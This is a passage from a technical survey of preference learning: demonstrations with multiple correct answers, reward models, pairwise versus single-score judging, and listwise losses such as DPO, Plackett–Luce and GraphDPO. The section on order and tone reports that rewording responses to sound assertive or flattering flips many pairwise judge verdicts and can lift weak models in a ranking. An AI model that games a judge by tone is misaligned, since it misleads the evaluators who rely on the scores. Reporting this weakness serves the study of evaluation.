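This is consistent with the finite guarantee. With n questions there are 2ⁿ + 1 such rules, so the number of demonstrations the formula requires grows in proportion to n.

Even when demonstrations are enough, learning from them can take a large number. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number needed for an error rate of ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers a question can have. With three correct answers, halving the error rate takes about eight times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as much data when the learner gets right-or-wrong feedback on its own answers. These figures are for the hardest classes, and other classes of similar complexity are much easier.

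Learning is harder when none of the candidate rules fits exactly. Suppose the same question comes up repeatedly, the demonstrator answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the correct answers vary. If 1 and 2 are both correct two-thirds of the time and only 3 is correct otherwise, then 1 and 2 are the best answers. But the demonstrations would look the same if the usually correct pair were 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, so the learner can't tell from them which pair is best. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that even with just three candidate rules, a learner's excess mistakes can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions. If the learner is also told whether each of its own answers was right, the excess grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number.

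Joshi and colleagues have a guarantee for imperfect demonstrations, but they measure success differently. For a sequence of questions, they score the learner by the rule that accepts the demonstrations most often. Pour and colleagues object that such a rule may also accept many wrong answers.

### Allowing two or more responses

Imperfect demonstrators also make learning slower. Joshi and colleagues measure the learner against the demonstrator's accuracy, and their bound on the data needed to come within ε of it rises from order 1/ε to order 1/ε² when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this increase is unavoidable in the worst case if the learner gives one response, but disappears if it may give two.

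Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% of the time for ε = 0.01. A learner that picks at random is right 50% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, it has to find out which answer is more common. It needs about 1,700 demonstrations for the majority answer to be correct 95% of the time, and halving ε quadruples that number. A learner that may return two responses needs no demonstrations, because it can return both a and b and be certain to include the correct one.

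With more possible answers, two responses can't cover them all, so the learner still needs data to find out which answers are worth including. But it no longer has to determine which of two almost equally good answers is better. The rates below apply to demonstrators of any quality and omit constant factors.

| What the learner must satisfy | One response | k responses, k ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance but unknown | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log\|R\| / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε |
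| Every rule in R at once | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε |

Going from one response to two improves the dependence on ε, unless the demonstrator is always correct, in which case a single response already achieves 1/ε.

More responses bring a smaller, separate benefit. If there is one true rule, the part of the bound that depends on the number of rules shrinks by a factor of log k, where k is the number of responses, so it is a quarter as large with 16 responses as with two. Joshi and colleagues had already found this benefit for perfect demonstrators.

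The learner behind these results again keeps a weight on each rule. It picks its k responses one at a time, each time choosing the response that satisfies the largest total weight of rules not yet satisfied. The rules that only its responses satisfy therefore weigh at least k times as much as the rules that only the demonstration satisfies. This means the learner can reduce the weights of the first group by a quarter and multiply those of the second by 1 + k/4 without increasing the total. No weight drops to zero, so a wrong demonstration never eliminates the true rule.

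The log k benefit can disappear when one model has to do as well as the demonstrator under every rule in R at once, as a developer might want if several standards of quality are plausible. An unlucky set of demonstrations could mislead the learner about any of the rules, and guarding against all of these possibilities adds a log|R| term that more responses don't reduce. Chakraborty and Ma prove that this term is unavoidable at very high accuracy, which with ten responses means ε below about 0.03%. They leave open whether it can be avoided at more ordinary levels.

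Their learner also chooses its k responses jointly so that they cover different possibilities, whereas people usually draw independent samples from one language model, as in pass@N. The rates for independent sampling are still unknown. The result also compares the learner's best response with the demonstrator's only one, so a user benefits only if they can tell which response is best.

### Checking and producing

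Recognising a good response may be easier than writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why it is worth going beyond maximum likelihood. The paper focuses on preference data and compares offline methods such as DPO, which fit the language model directly to that data, with online methods such as InstructGPT's, which first fit a reward model to it.

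In theory, the detour through a reward model shouldn't help. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the language model adds no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same model. Any policy π defines a reward, and any reward r defines a policy:

r(x, y) = log π(y|x)  and  π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

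where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is the best one for r if training also rewards unpredictability. With r as the score, both methods in their simplest form minimise the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model, so if they search the same set of functions and optimise perfectly, they find the same answer.

In practice, online DPO did better than offline DPO when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to write summaries. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons and the DPO loss. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online DPO also improved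 a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data.

They argue that this happens because the rule for a good summary is simpler than the skill of writing one, and networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. They give the example of a maze, where one can recognise a good route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell to produce one. On this view, learning a simple reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches among all policies.

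Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of N summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better. Reward models that had to express their scores as token-by-token probabilities, as a policy does, were worse at predicting held-out comparisons than reward models trained on the same data without that constraint. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain probably didn't come just from having more samples.

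The most direct tests made producing a summary about as easy as checking one. With two-word summaries, an online round raised the offline model's win rate by only about one point. In another test, the researchers scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference. A checker for this measure has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can write it out. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

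These tests are good evidence but not conclusive. Two-word summaries, for example, may also differ less in quality, which would leave less room for any method to improve them. The experiments cover one type of task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others they considered. They also expect the gap to close with unlimited comparisons, though it stayed about the same across the dataset sizes they tried.

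Their reward model has an advantage over Joshi and colleagues' learner because it is trained on rejected responses as well as good ones. Correct demonstrations alone often can't identify the true rule, as the strict and lenient rules showed, so that learner has to hedge. But these experiments include pretraining, which the theory of demonstrations does not. The reward model and the language model started from the same pretrained and fine-tuned network, and learning to check responses first still helped.

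## How verdicts change when candidates are seen together

Swamy and colleagues' reward model scored one summary at a time. Showing annotators or model judges several responses side by side can change which one they choose.

### Scores, pairs and lists

If a developer wants to evaluate eight responses to one prompt, the number and content of the judgements depend on how many responses the judge sees at once.

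| Protocol | Judgements for eight responses | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | A score for each, with ties where scores are equal |
| Compare every pair | 28, or 56 with both orders | The winner of each pair |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | The order, without distances |

Only single scores can show that all eight responses are poor. According to *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for open-ended tasks, pairwise comparison is often more stable than single scoring when responses differ subtly, but it takes more computation and is sensitive to the order of the two responses. Leaving out some comparisons reduces the computation. One method described in *RankBuffer* (2026) needs 14 matches for eight responses, or 28 calls to a model judge, because the model judges each match in both orders.

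Ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A ranking gives only the order of the responses, though the guide claims it also captures how much better one is than another.

Separate comparisons can also contradict one another. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that a model judge sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. A single ranking can't contain this kind of contradiction, but the judge that produced it may be no more consistent.

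For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge, paying $150 for 24,600 single ratings and $600 for 46,500 pairwise comparisons, each run in both orders. That is about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. Each instruction had five responses, which make ten pairs, so comparing them cost about four times as much as rating them.

### People reverse their preferences

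Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people can prefer one of two options when they see both together and the other when they see each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay.

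The table gives the average offers from this experiment and two of Hsee's others. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues review all three in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999).

| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Programmer, 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
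| Programmer, 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| CD changer, 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer, 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $204 | $256 |

Students offered more for the larger dictionary than for the smaller one when they saw both, but less when each student saw only one. The difference between the offers made separately is weak evidence (p = 0.1), but the reversal is highly significant (p < 0.001).

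Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When students see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give that quality more weight.

The CD changer experiment tested this explanation directly. Every participant learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but some also learned that most CD changers had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. With that information, those who saw only one machine offered $222 for the low-distortion model and $177 for the other, and the reversal disappeared. The reversal therefore came from not knowing the scale, which people can learn from either a comparison or a sentence of explanation.

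The same could happen with model responses. A reader notices a rude tone at once, but may not realise that a list of six side effects is incomplete until they see a list of twelve. Comparing responses side by side helps readers catch such omissions. But a chatbot user usually sees only one response, so annotators who compare two may also reward differences that the user would never notice or care about.

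### Rating and comparing model responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover tested both protocols on responses from Alpaca. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into verdicts on pairs, counting equal ratings as a tie, and checked whether these matched the annotators' direct comparisons.

| Result for a pair | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
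|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one protocol only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The researchers emphasise that ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Most of this disagreement comes from ties, and much of the rest may be ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers compared one annotator's pairwise verdicts with the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, human verdicts from ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the protocol produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

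There is also some evidence of a systematic difference. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from DaVinci003. In side-by-side judgements, Alpaca without selection won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-based picks 39.2% and the comparison-based picks 45.1%. When people rated each response alone, the two kinds of pick improved on Alpaca by about the same amount, 5.0 and 4.3 points. The advantage of training on comparisons appeared only when the evaluation also used comparisons. But with 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so this result needs replication.

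### Order and tone

The order of the responses can affect the verdict of any judge that reads several in one prompt, so researchers commonly run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Bansal, Dang and Grover counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, which probably explains some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's many ties. Tripathi and colleagues instead combined the probabilities from both orders. They left GPT models out of their tests partly because these models strongly favoured one position and did not expose the probabilities needed to correct for it.

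Reversing a longer list is not enough to measure the effect of order, because a model judge can also change its ranking between two runs with the same order. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), judges ranked four responses from the standpoint of a described person, once in each of two opposite orders. The researchers did not repeat either order, so they could not separate the effect of order from random variation.

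Human raters were not a reliable standard on this task either. In a sample of 20, two raters ordered a pair of responses the same way 48.4% of the time, chose the same winner 33.0% of the time and gave the same full ranking 6.4% of the time. Random rankings would agree 50%, 25% and 4.2% of the time, so a model judge that disagrees with one of these raters isn't necessarily wrong.

A judge's ranking of two responses can also depend on the other candidates. Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing the third response in a list reversed a Llama 3 judge's order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

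Their main experiments concern tone. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and recorded which response a judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the rewriting changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on single scores.

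In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt and differed only in tone. The judges had to assess the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges scoring each response separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing the two responses declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Neither result alone proves that single scoring is more accurate, because a judge that gave every response a 5 would never change its verdict and would always declare a tie. The stronger evidence comes from pairs in which one response broke some of the formatting instructions. With neutral wording, the judge usually identified the better response under both protocols. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that response had broken only one or two of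 the three instructions. The accuracy of single scoring hardly changed.

A developer could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six older models on MT-Bench, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise comparisons but moved less in the ranking based on single scores.

Scoring responses one at a time looks safer for checking whether they follow explicit instructions. Pairwise judgement may be better for choosing between two good essays, because it is more sensitive to small differences. Hsee's results suggest a compromise in which the judge scores each response alone but is told what poor, average and excellent responses look like.

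### Choosing among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on larger sets of responses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. In five of them, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Judges score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of such a drop comes from having to beat three wrong responses instead of one. A judge that beats each wrong response 90% of the time, independently, beats all three only 73% of the time.

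The sixth area, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good judge should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training on the judge's scores could teach a model to prefer "red" to "green" for no reason, which would reduce variety.

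An ordinary reward model scores each response alone, so the order of the candidates can't affect its scores. For generative judges, which are language models that write a verdict, Malik and colleagues tried two prompts. One showed all four responses and asked for the best, and the other asked for a rating of each response from 1 to 10. Several candidates often received the same rating. The researchers report whichever prompt worked better for each model, so their results don't show which prompt is better overall.

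The best reward model had 8 billion parameters and averaged 84.1%, ahead of two much larger general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). Gemini was better at maths, scoring 89.8% against the reward model's 77.6%. The hardest area was following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", where the best reward model scored 66.3%.

Several later systems use judges that read the whole set before scoring any of it. The judge in *RMGAP* (2026) sees four responses in shuffled order, ranks them, and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a judge ranks a group of G responses, and the response at position i, counting from zero, gets the reward

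r = 1 − 2i/(G − 1)

With four responses, the rewards are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, so the second and third responses get different rewards even if they are equally good. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) avoids this by letting the judge sort responses into tiers. If A is best, B and C are equal and D is worst, their scores before centring are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all the responses are equal, all get zero after centring, so this reward favours none of them. But Tripathi and colleagues' pairwise judges rarely chose a tie when they had the option, so allowing ties may not be enough to make judges declare them.

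### A verdict is also a response

Generative judges use the same ability as Gupta and colleagues' dialogue model, which learned through SFT to pick the best of four replies. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes their usual form. The prompt contains instructions, the user's request and two responses, and the judge's preference is the log-probability that it gives to the verdict "A" or "B". With N candidates y₁ to y_N and the correct verdict v, the SFT loss is

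L_judge(θ) = −log p_θ(v | x, y₁, …, y_N)

This is the ordinary loss on a single response. The candidates are part of the prompt, and the single response is the verdict.

FLAN's classification prompts were an early version of this format, with short labels as the candidates. They listed the permitted answers, so the model read all the options before answering.

Cross-entropy works as a comparison here because the possible verdicts share one softmax, so raising the probability of one lowers the total probability of the others, as with candidates A to D in the earlier example. If the target is the full ranking "A, B, C, D", the model also learns how to rank the candidates below the winner.

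A model that writes responses is given only the request, and no rival response appears in its SFT loss. A model could learn to choose A every time it is given the four candidates and still write B twice as often as A when given only the request. The two skills share weights, so training one may affect the other, but the judge's loss doesn't require the writer to improve. To train the writer on the comparison, a developer has to put the comparison into the writer's loss, or use the verdicts to choose its training targets or set its rewards.

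### Whether better judges make better writers

In tests by Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, instruction tuning helped models pick from a list but hardly changed how they ranked statements by probability, so the two skills can improve separately. Skill at writing does seem to carry over to judging. Malik and colleagues used the same preference data to build reward models from Llama 3.1 8B before and after its general post-training. The reward model built from the earlier version scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2, and the one built from the post-trained version scored 72.8%.

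A direct test of the opposite direction would train a model only to give verdicts and then measure its writing. Malik and colleagues ran a related test of whether a better judge helps a separate writer. In one experiment, the writer, Tülu 3 8B after SFT, produced 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked the best. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks.

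In a second experiment, the researchers used 17 reward models to train the writer with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. Better judging often didn't improve the writer. The table shows three of these models. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Writer after PPO |
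|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, strong version | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, weaker version | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The model being trained scored 54.1 before PPO. The Llama-based reward model was the most accurate of the three and picked the best responses, but training with it barely raised that score. The weaker Tülu-based reward model raised it by six points. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model worked best for training when it came from the same family as the model being trained and its training prompts resembled those used for PPO. Very inaccurate reward models did harm, and one that scored 6.1% on the benchmark lowered the trained model's score to 38.0. So a reward model must be reasonably accurate to be useful in training, but beyond that, accuracy alone predicts little about how much the trained model will improve.

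### Comparing responses to different instructions

All the comparisons so far are between responses to the same prompt, so they don't measure how good the responses to one prompt are relative to those for another. Suppose one prompt has responses of quality 9 and 8 out of 10, and another has responses of quality 4 and 3. A preference dataset labels the 8 "rejected" and the 4 "chosen", although the 8 is much better.

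In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) showed annotators two instructions, each with one response, and asked which response answered its own instruction better. In one example, a user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the response suggests dry skin and a bath. Another user asks for chili recipes, and the response says that it has no experience in cooking. Each response had lost to another response to the same instruction, but the annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

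The researchers used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and collected judgements from people and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called the two equal in another 28%. These verdicts needn't contradict the original ones, since a response can beat a poor rival and still be poor, but some will be errors. Human agreement was 62% on summaries and 68.8% on helpfulness, compared with 69% and 70.1% for responses to the same instruction.

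To train on these judgements, the researchers proposed joint preference optimisation (JPO). Let (I_w, R_w) be the preferred instruction and response, (I_l, R_l) the rejected ones, and p_ref the frozen model from which training starts. The loss is the mean over comparisons of

−log σ(β × [log (p_θ(I_w, R_w) / p_ref(I_w, R_w)) − log (p_θ(I_l, R_l) / p_ref(I_l, R_l))])

The loss falls when training raises the preferred pair's probability, relative to the starting model, more than it raises the rejected pair's. The constant β sets how strongly a given change counts. The probability of a pair with instruction I and response R is p(I) × p(R | I). If both pairs have the same instruction, p(I) cancels and the loss becomes that of DPO. If the instructions differ, p(I) remains, so the model can also lower the loss by making the preferred pair's instruction more probable, which doesn't improve any response.

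Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with both methods and measured how often its responses beat the reference responses in the datasets. JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on helpfulness. JPO trained on about twice as many comparisons, because it used the new ones as well as the old. When it trained on the same number as DPO, half of each kind, it still led by 4.2 points on summaries. Using only comparisons between different instructions gave a win rate of 71.7%, almost the same as the 71.9% for the equal-sized mix. GPT-3.5 Turbo both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

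The method needs no new responses, because 1,000 instructions with one response each already allow 499,500 comparisons. The benefit of adding comparisons levels off, though, and on summaries, going from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the win rate by less than one point. Some comparisons also make little sense. In the researchers' example, an annotator comparing a response about cooking fried rice with a response to someone who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi would have to weigh helpfulness in one against harm in the other. The researchers suggest comparing only instructions that are reasonably similar.

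## Training on rankings and on accepted and rejected groups

A developer can build comparisons between responses into a language model's own loss by using the probabilities that the model assigns to those responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this for two responses at a time. Its loss comes from a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A similar model for longer lists gives a loss for whole rankings.

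### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a score r and assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

Here x is the prompt, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and u = exp(r) is a candidate's strength. If we use the model's probabilities as strengths in the four-candidate example, A has 0.2 and B has 0.4, so we expect people to choose A over B one time in three. OpenAI used this formula to train InstructGPT's reward model.

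*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says the formula assumes that only differences between scores matter and that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice. For example, the preferences of Tripathi and colleagues' model judges were sometimes not transitive.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed with DPO that a developer can use such comparisons without training a separate reward model. They started from the same goal as InstructGPT's last stage:

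maximise the mean of r(x, y), minus β × KL(p_θ‖p_ref)

p_θ is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model (usually the model after SFT), and β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

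Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. What remains of the reward is the implicit score,

g(y) = β × log[p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

Putting implicit scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

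L_DPO(θ) = the mean, over pairs, of −log σ(g(y_w) − g(y_l))

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every implicit score is 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can also fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

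A pair provides no direct training signal about any other response. If a developer samples all four candidates and trains only on the best, A, and the worst, D, the loss raises A's score, lowers D's by the same amount and does not directly change B's or C's.

### A ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a full ranking. It assumes that a person first chooses the best of all the candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to strength:

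P(A, B, C, D) = u_A/(u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D) × u_B/(u_B + u_C + u_D) × u_C/(u_C + u_D)

With the example's probabilities as strengths, the true ranking has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.075. The most probable ranking is B, C, A, D, at 0.133. The listwise loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true ranking's probability, or 2.59 here.

If we exchange the probabilities of B and D, which leaves the SFT loss on A unchanged, the listwise loss rises to 4.54.

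Each choice changes the scores by the same rule as the SFT step on A, applied to the candidates that remain.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A from all four | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Choose B from B, C and D | – | +0.5 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Choose C from C and D | – | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.425 | −0.475 |

The second stage raises B's score by more than the first lowers it, and D's score falls the most. After a step of size 1, the probabilities of A to D are 0.39, 0.39, 0.17 and 0.05. B's probability falls slightly from 0.40 because A's score rises much more, but B goes from four times as probable as D to about seven times. The SFT step had reduced that ratio to three. However, A becomes only slightly more probable than B, whereas the SFT step made it about 1.7 times as probable.

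This calculation leaves out the reference model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes it by using exp(g) as the strength, and Z(x) cancels at every stage, as it does in DPO. With two candidates, the loss is exactly the DPO loss. At the start of training, the four candidates have equal strengths, so the first step is proportional to +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, whatever probabilities the model gave them.

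Splitting the ranking into its six pairs and adding up their Bradley–Terry losses gives a similar result in the example. When scaled so that A again gains 0.8, the changes are +0.80, −0.02, −0.39 and −0.39. So most of the difference from DPO on one pair comes from using all the candidates, and less comes from using Plackett–Luce instead of many pairs.

### Listwise methods from 2023 to 2026

RRHF, an early method from 2023, ranks responses by their average log-probability per token. It penalises the model whenever a worse response gets a higher average than a better one, and adds ordinary SFT on the best response. PRO, also from 2023, applies the Plackett–Luce loss to an ordered list. LiPO, from 2024, borrows from search-engine research and gives more weight to pairs of responses if swapping them would do more damage to the whole ranking.

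Later comparisons don't show that training on a ranking is enough to beat DPO. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Judges tend to favour long responses, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. On this measure, RRHF scored 31.0% and DPO scored 41.2%.

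Tang and Feng's contribution is to treat preference training as a problem in choice modelling, the field in which economists and marketing researchers predict which product people will pick from a set. Any choice model then gives a training loss if it depends only on the candidates' scores and its likelihood is practical to compute. The loss can also use partial rankings, such as an annotator's two favourites out of five. In the four-candidate example, a top-two ranking stops after the second stage in the table, so the changes are +0.8, +0.1, −0.675 and −0.225. C now falls further than D because the two are not ranked against each other.

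Their best method uses a choice model called Mallows-RMJ, which depends only on the order of the scores. When the annotator names a single winner, the loss is a smoothed count of the candidates the model scores above the winner. In the example, if the model's probabilities were its scores, the count for A would be two. Prompts on which preferences seem clearer get more weight.

| Training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
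|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| DPO, one pair | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| DPO, all pairs from a top-two ranking | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ, one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% |

Mallows-RMJ's raw win rate was almost 13 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled rate was less than one point higher, so much of its advantage may come from longer responses. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, had the best length-controlled rate, at 44.2%. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO had a higher length-controlled rate than Mallows-RMJ, 58.0% to 55.6%. On Mistral-7B, Mallows-RMJ won on both measures.

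In the table, training on all the pairs gave a much lower win rate than both training on one pair and training with Plackett–Luce. The four-candidate calculation doesn't explain this, but overfitting might, since OpenAI had seen it with overlapping pairs.

Longer rankings were not clearly better. With five candidates, asking for the best two, three or four gave raw win rates of 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker candidates is harder to judge and adds noise.

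Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, deal with a different weakness of strict rankings. If a test marks each answer to a maths problem right or wrong, eight answers fall into at most two groups. A method that needs a strict order has to invent one within each group. Their method, GraphDPO, compares each response only with strictly worse ones:

loss for response i = −log[exp(g_i) / (exp(g_i) + the sum of exp(g_k) over all k worse than i)]

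It averages these losses over the responses that are better than at least one other. If the candidates have a strict order, this average is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by the number of stages. Suppose B and C are equally good. With the model's probabilities again used as strengths, the changes to A, B, C and D before averaging are +0.8, −0.2, −0.05 and −0.55. A strict ranking with B ahead of C would have raised B by 0.1 and lowered C by 0.425, even though the two are equally good.

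For programming problems, Liu and colleagues group programs by the share of tests they pass. In one of their examples, two programs pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. The method compares only programs from different groups, which gives 21 comparisons. Programs that pass the same share of tests count as tied, even if they pass different tests. The method can add a reference solution at the top of the ranking, which helps most when there are few samples. On the GSM8K maths test, GraphDPO without reference solutions scored 92.4%, against 88.8% for PRO with the same number of samples.

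Rankings can also be wrong, and this is the problem that Wu and colleagues address. They assume that the recorded ranking may be unreliable and mix in the ranking that would cost the model most:

L_robust = (1 − ρ) × L(recorded ranking) + ρ × L(worst-case ranking)

With K candidates there are K! possible rankings, but the researchers prove that the worst case is the one that lists the candidates in ascending order of their current scores. In the four-candidate example, that ranking is D, A, C, B, which has a loss of 4.65. With ρ = 0.05, the total loss is 0.95 × 2.59 + 0.05 × 4.65, or 2.69. The worst-case term grows as the scores spread apart, so it discourages the model from becoming too confident in any ranking.

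The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four rated responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings, then measured how well an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked held-out responses. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Corruption of the training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
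|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Worse response moved to the top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Worse response moved to the top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The correction made results slightly worse when the rankings were clean and slightly better when they were corrupt. It helped most when every ranking had the wrong winner, but no method ranked well in that case. Errors at the top of a ranking do more damage to Plackett–Luce because the first choice involves all the candidates. The table shows a larger and more consistent difference between DPO and the two listwise losses, though DPO was slightly ahead on a 0.6-billion-parameter model when the rankings were clean.

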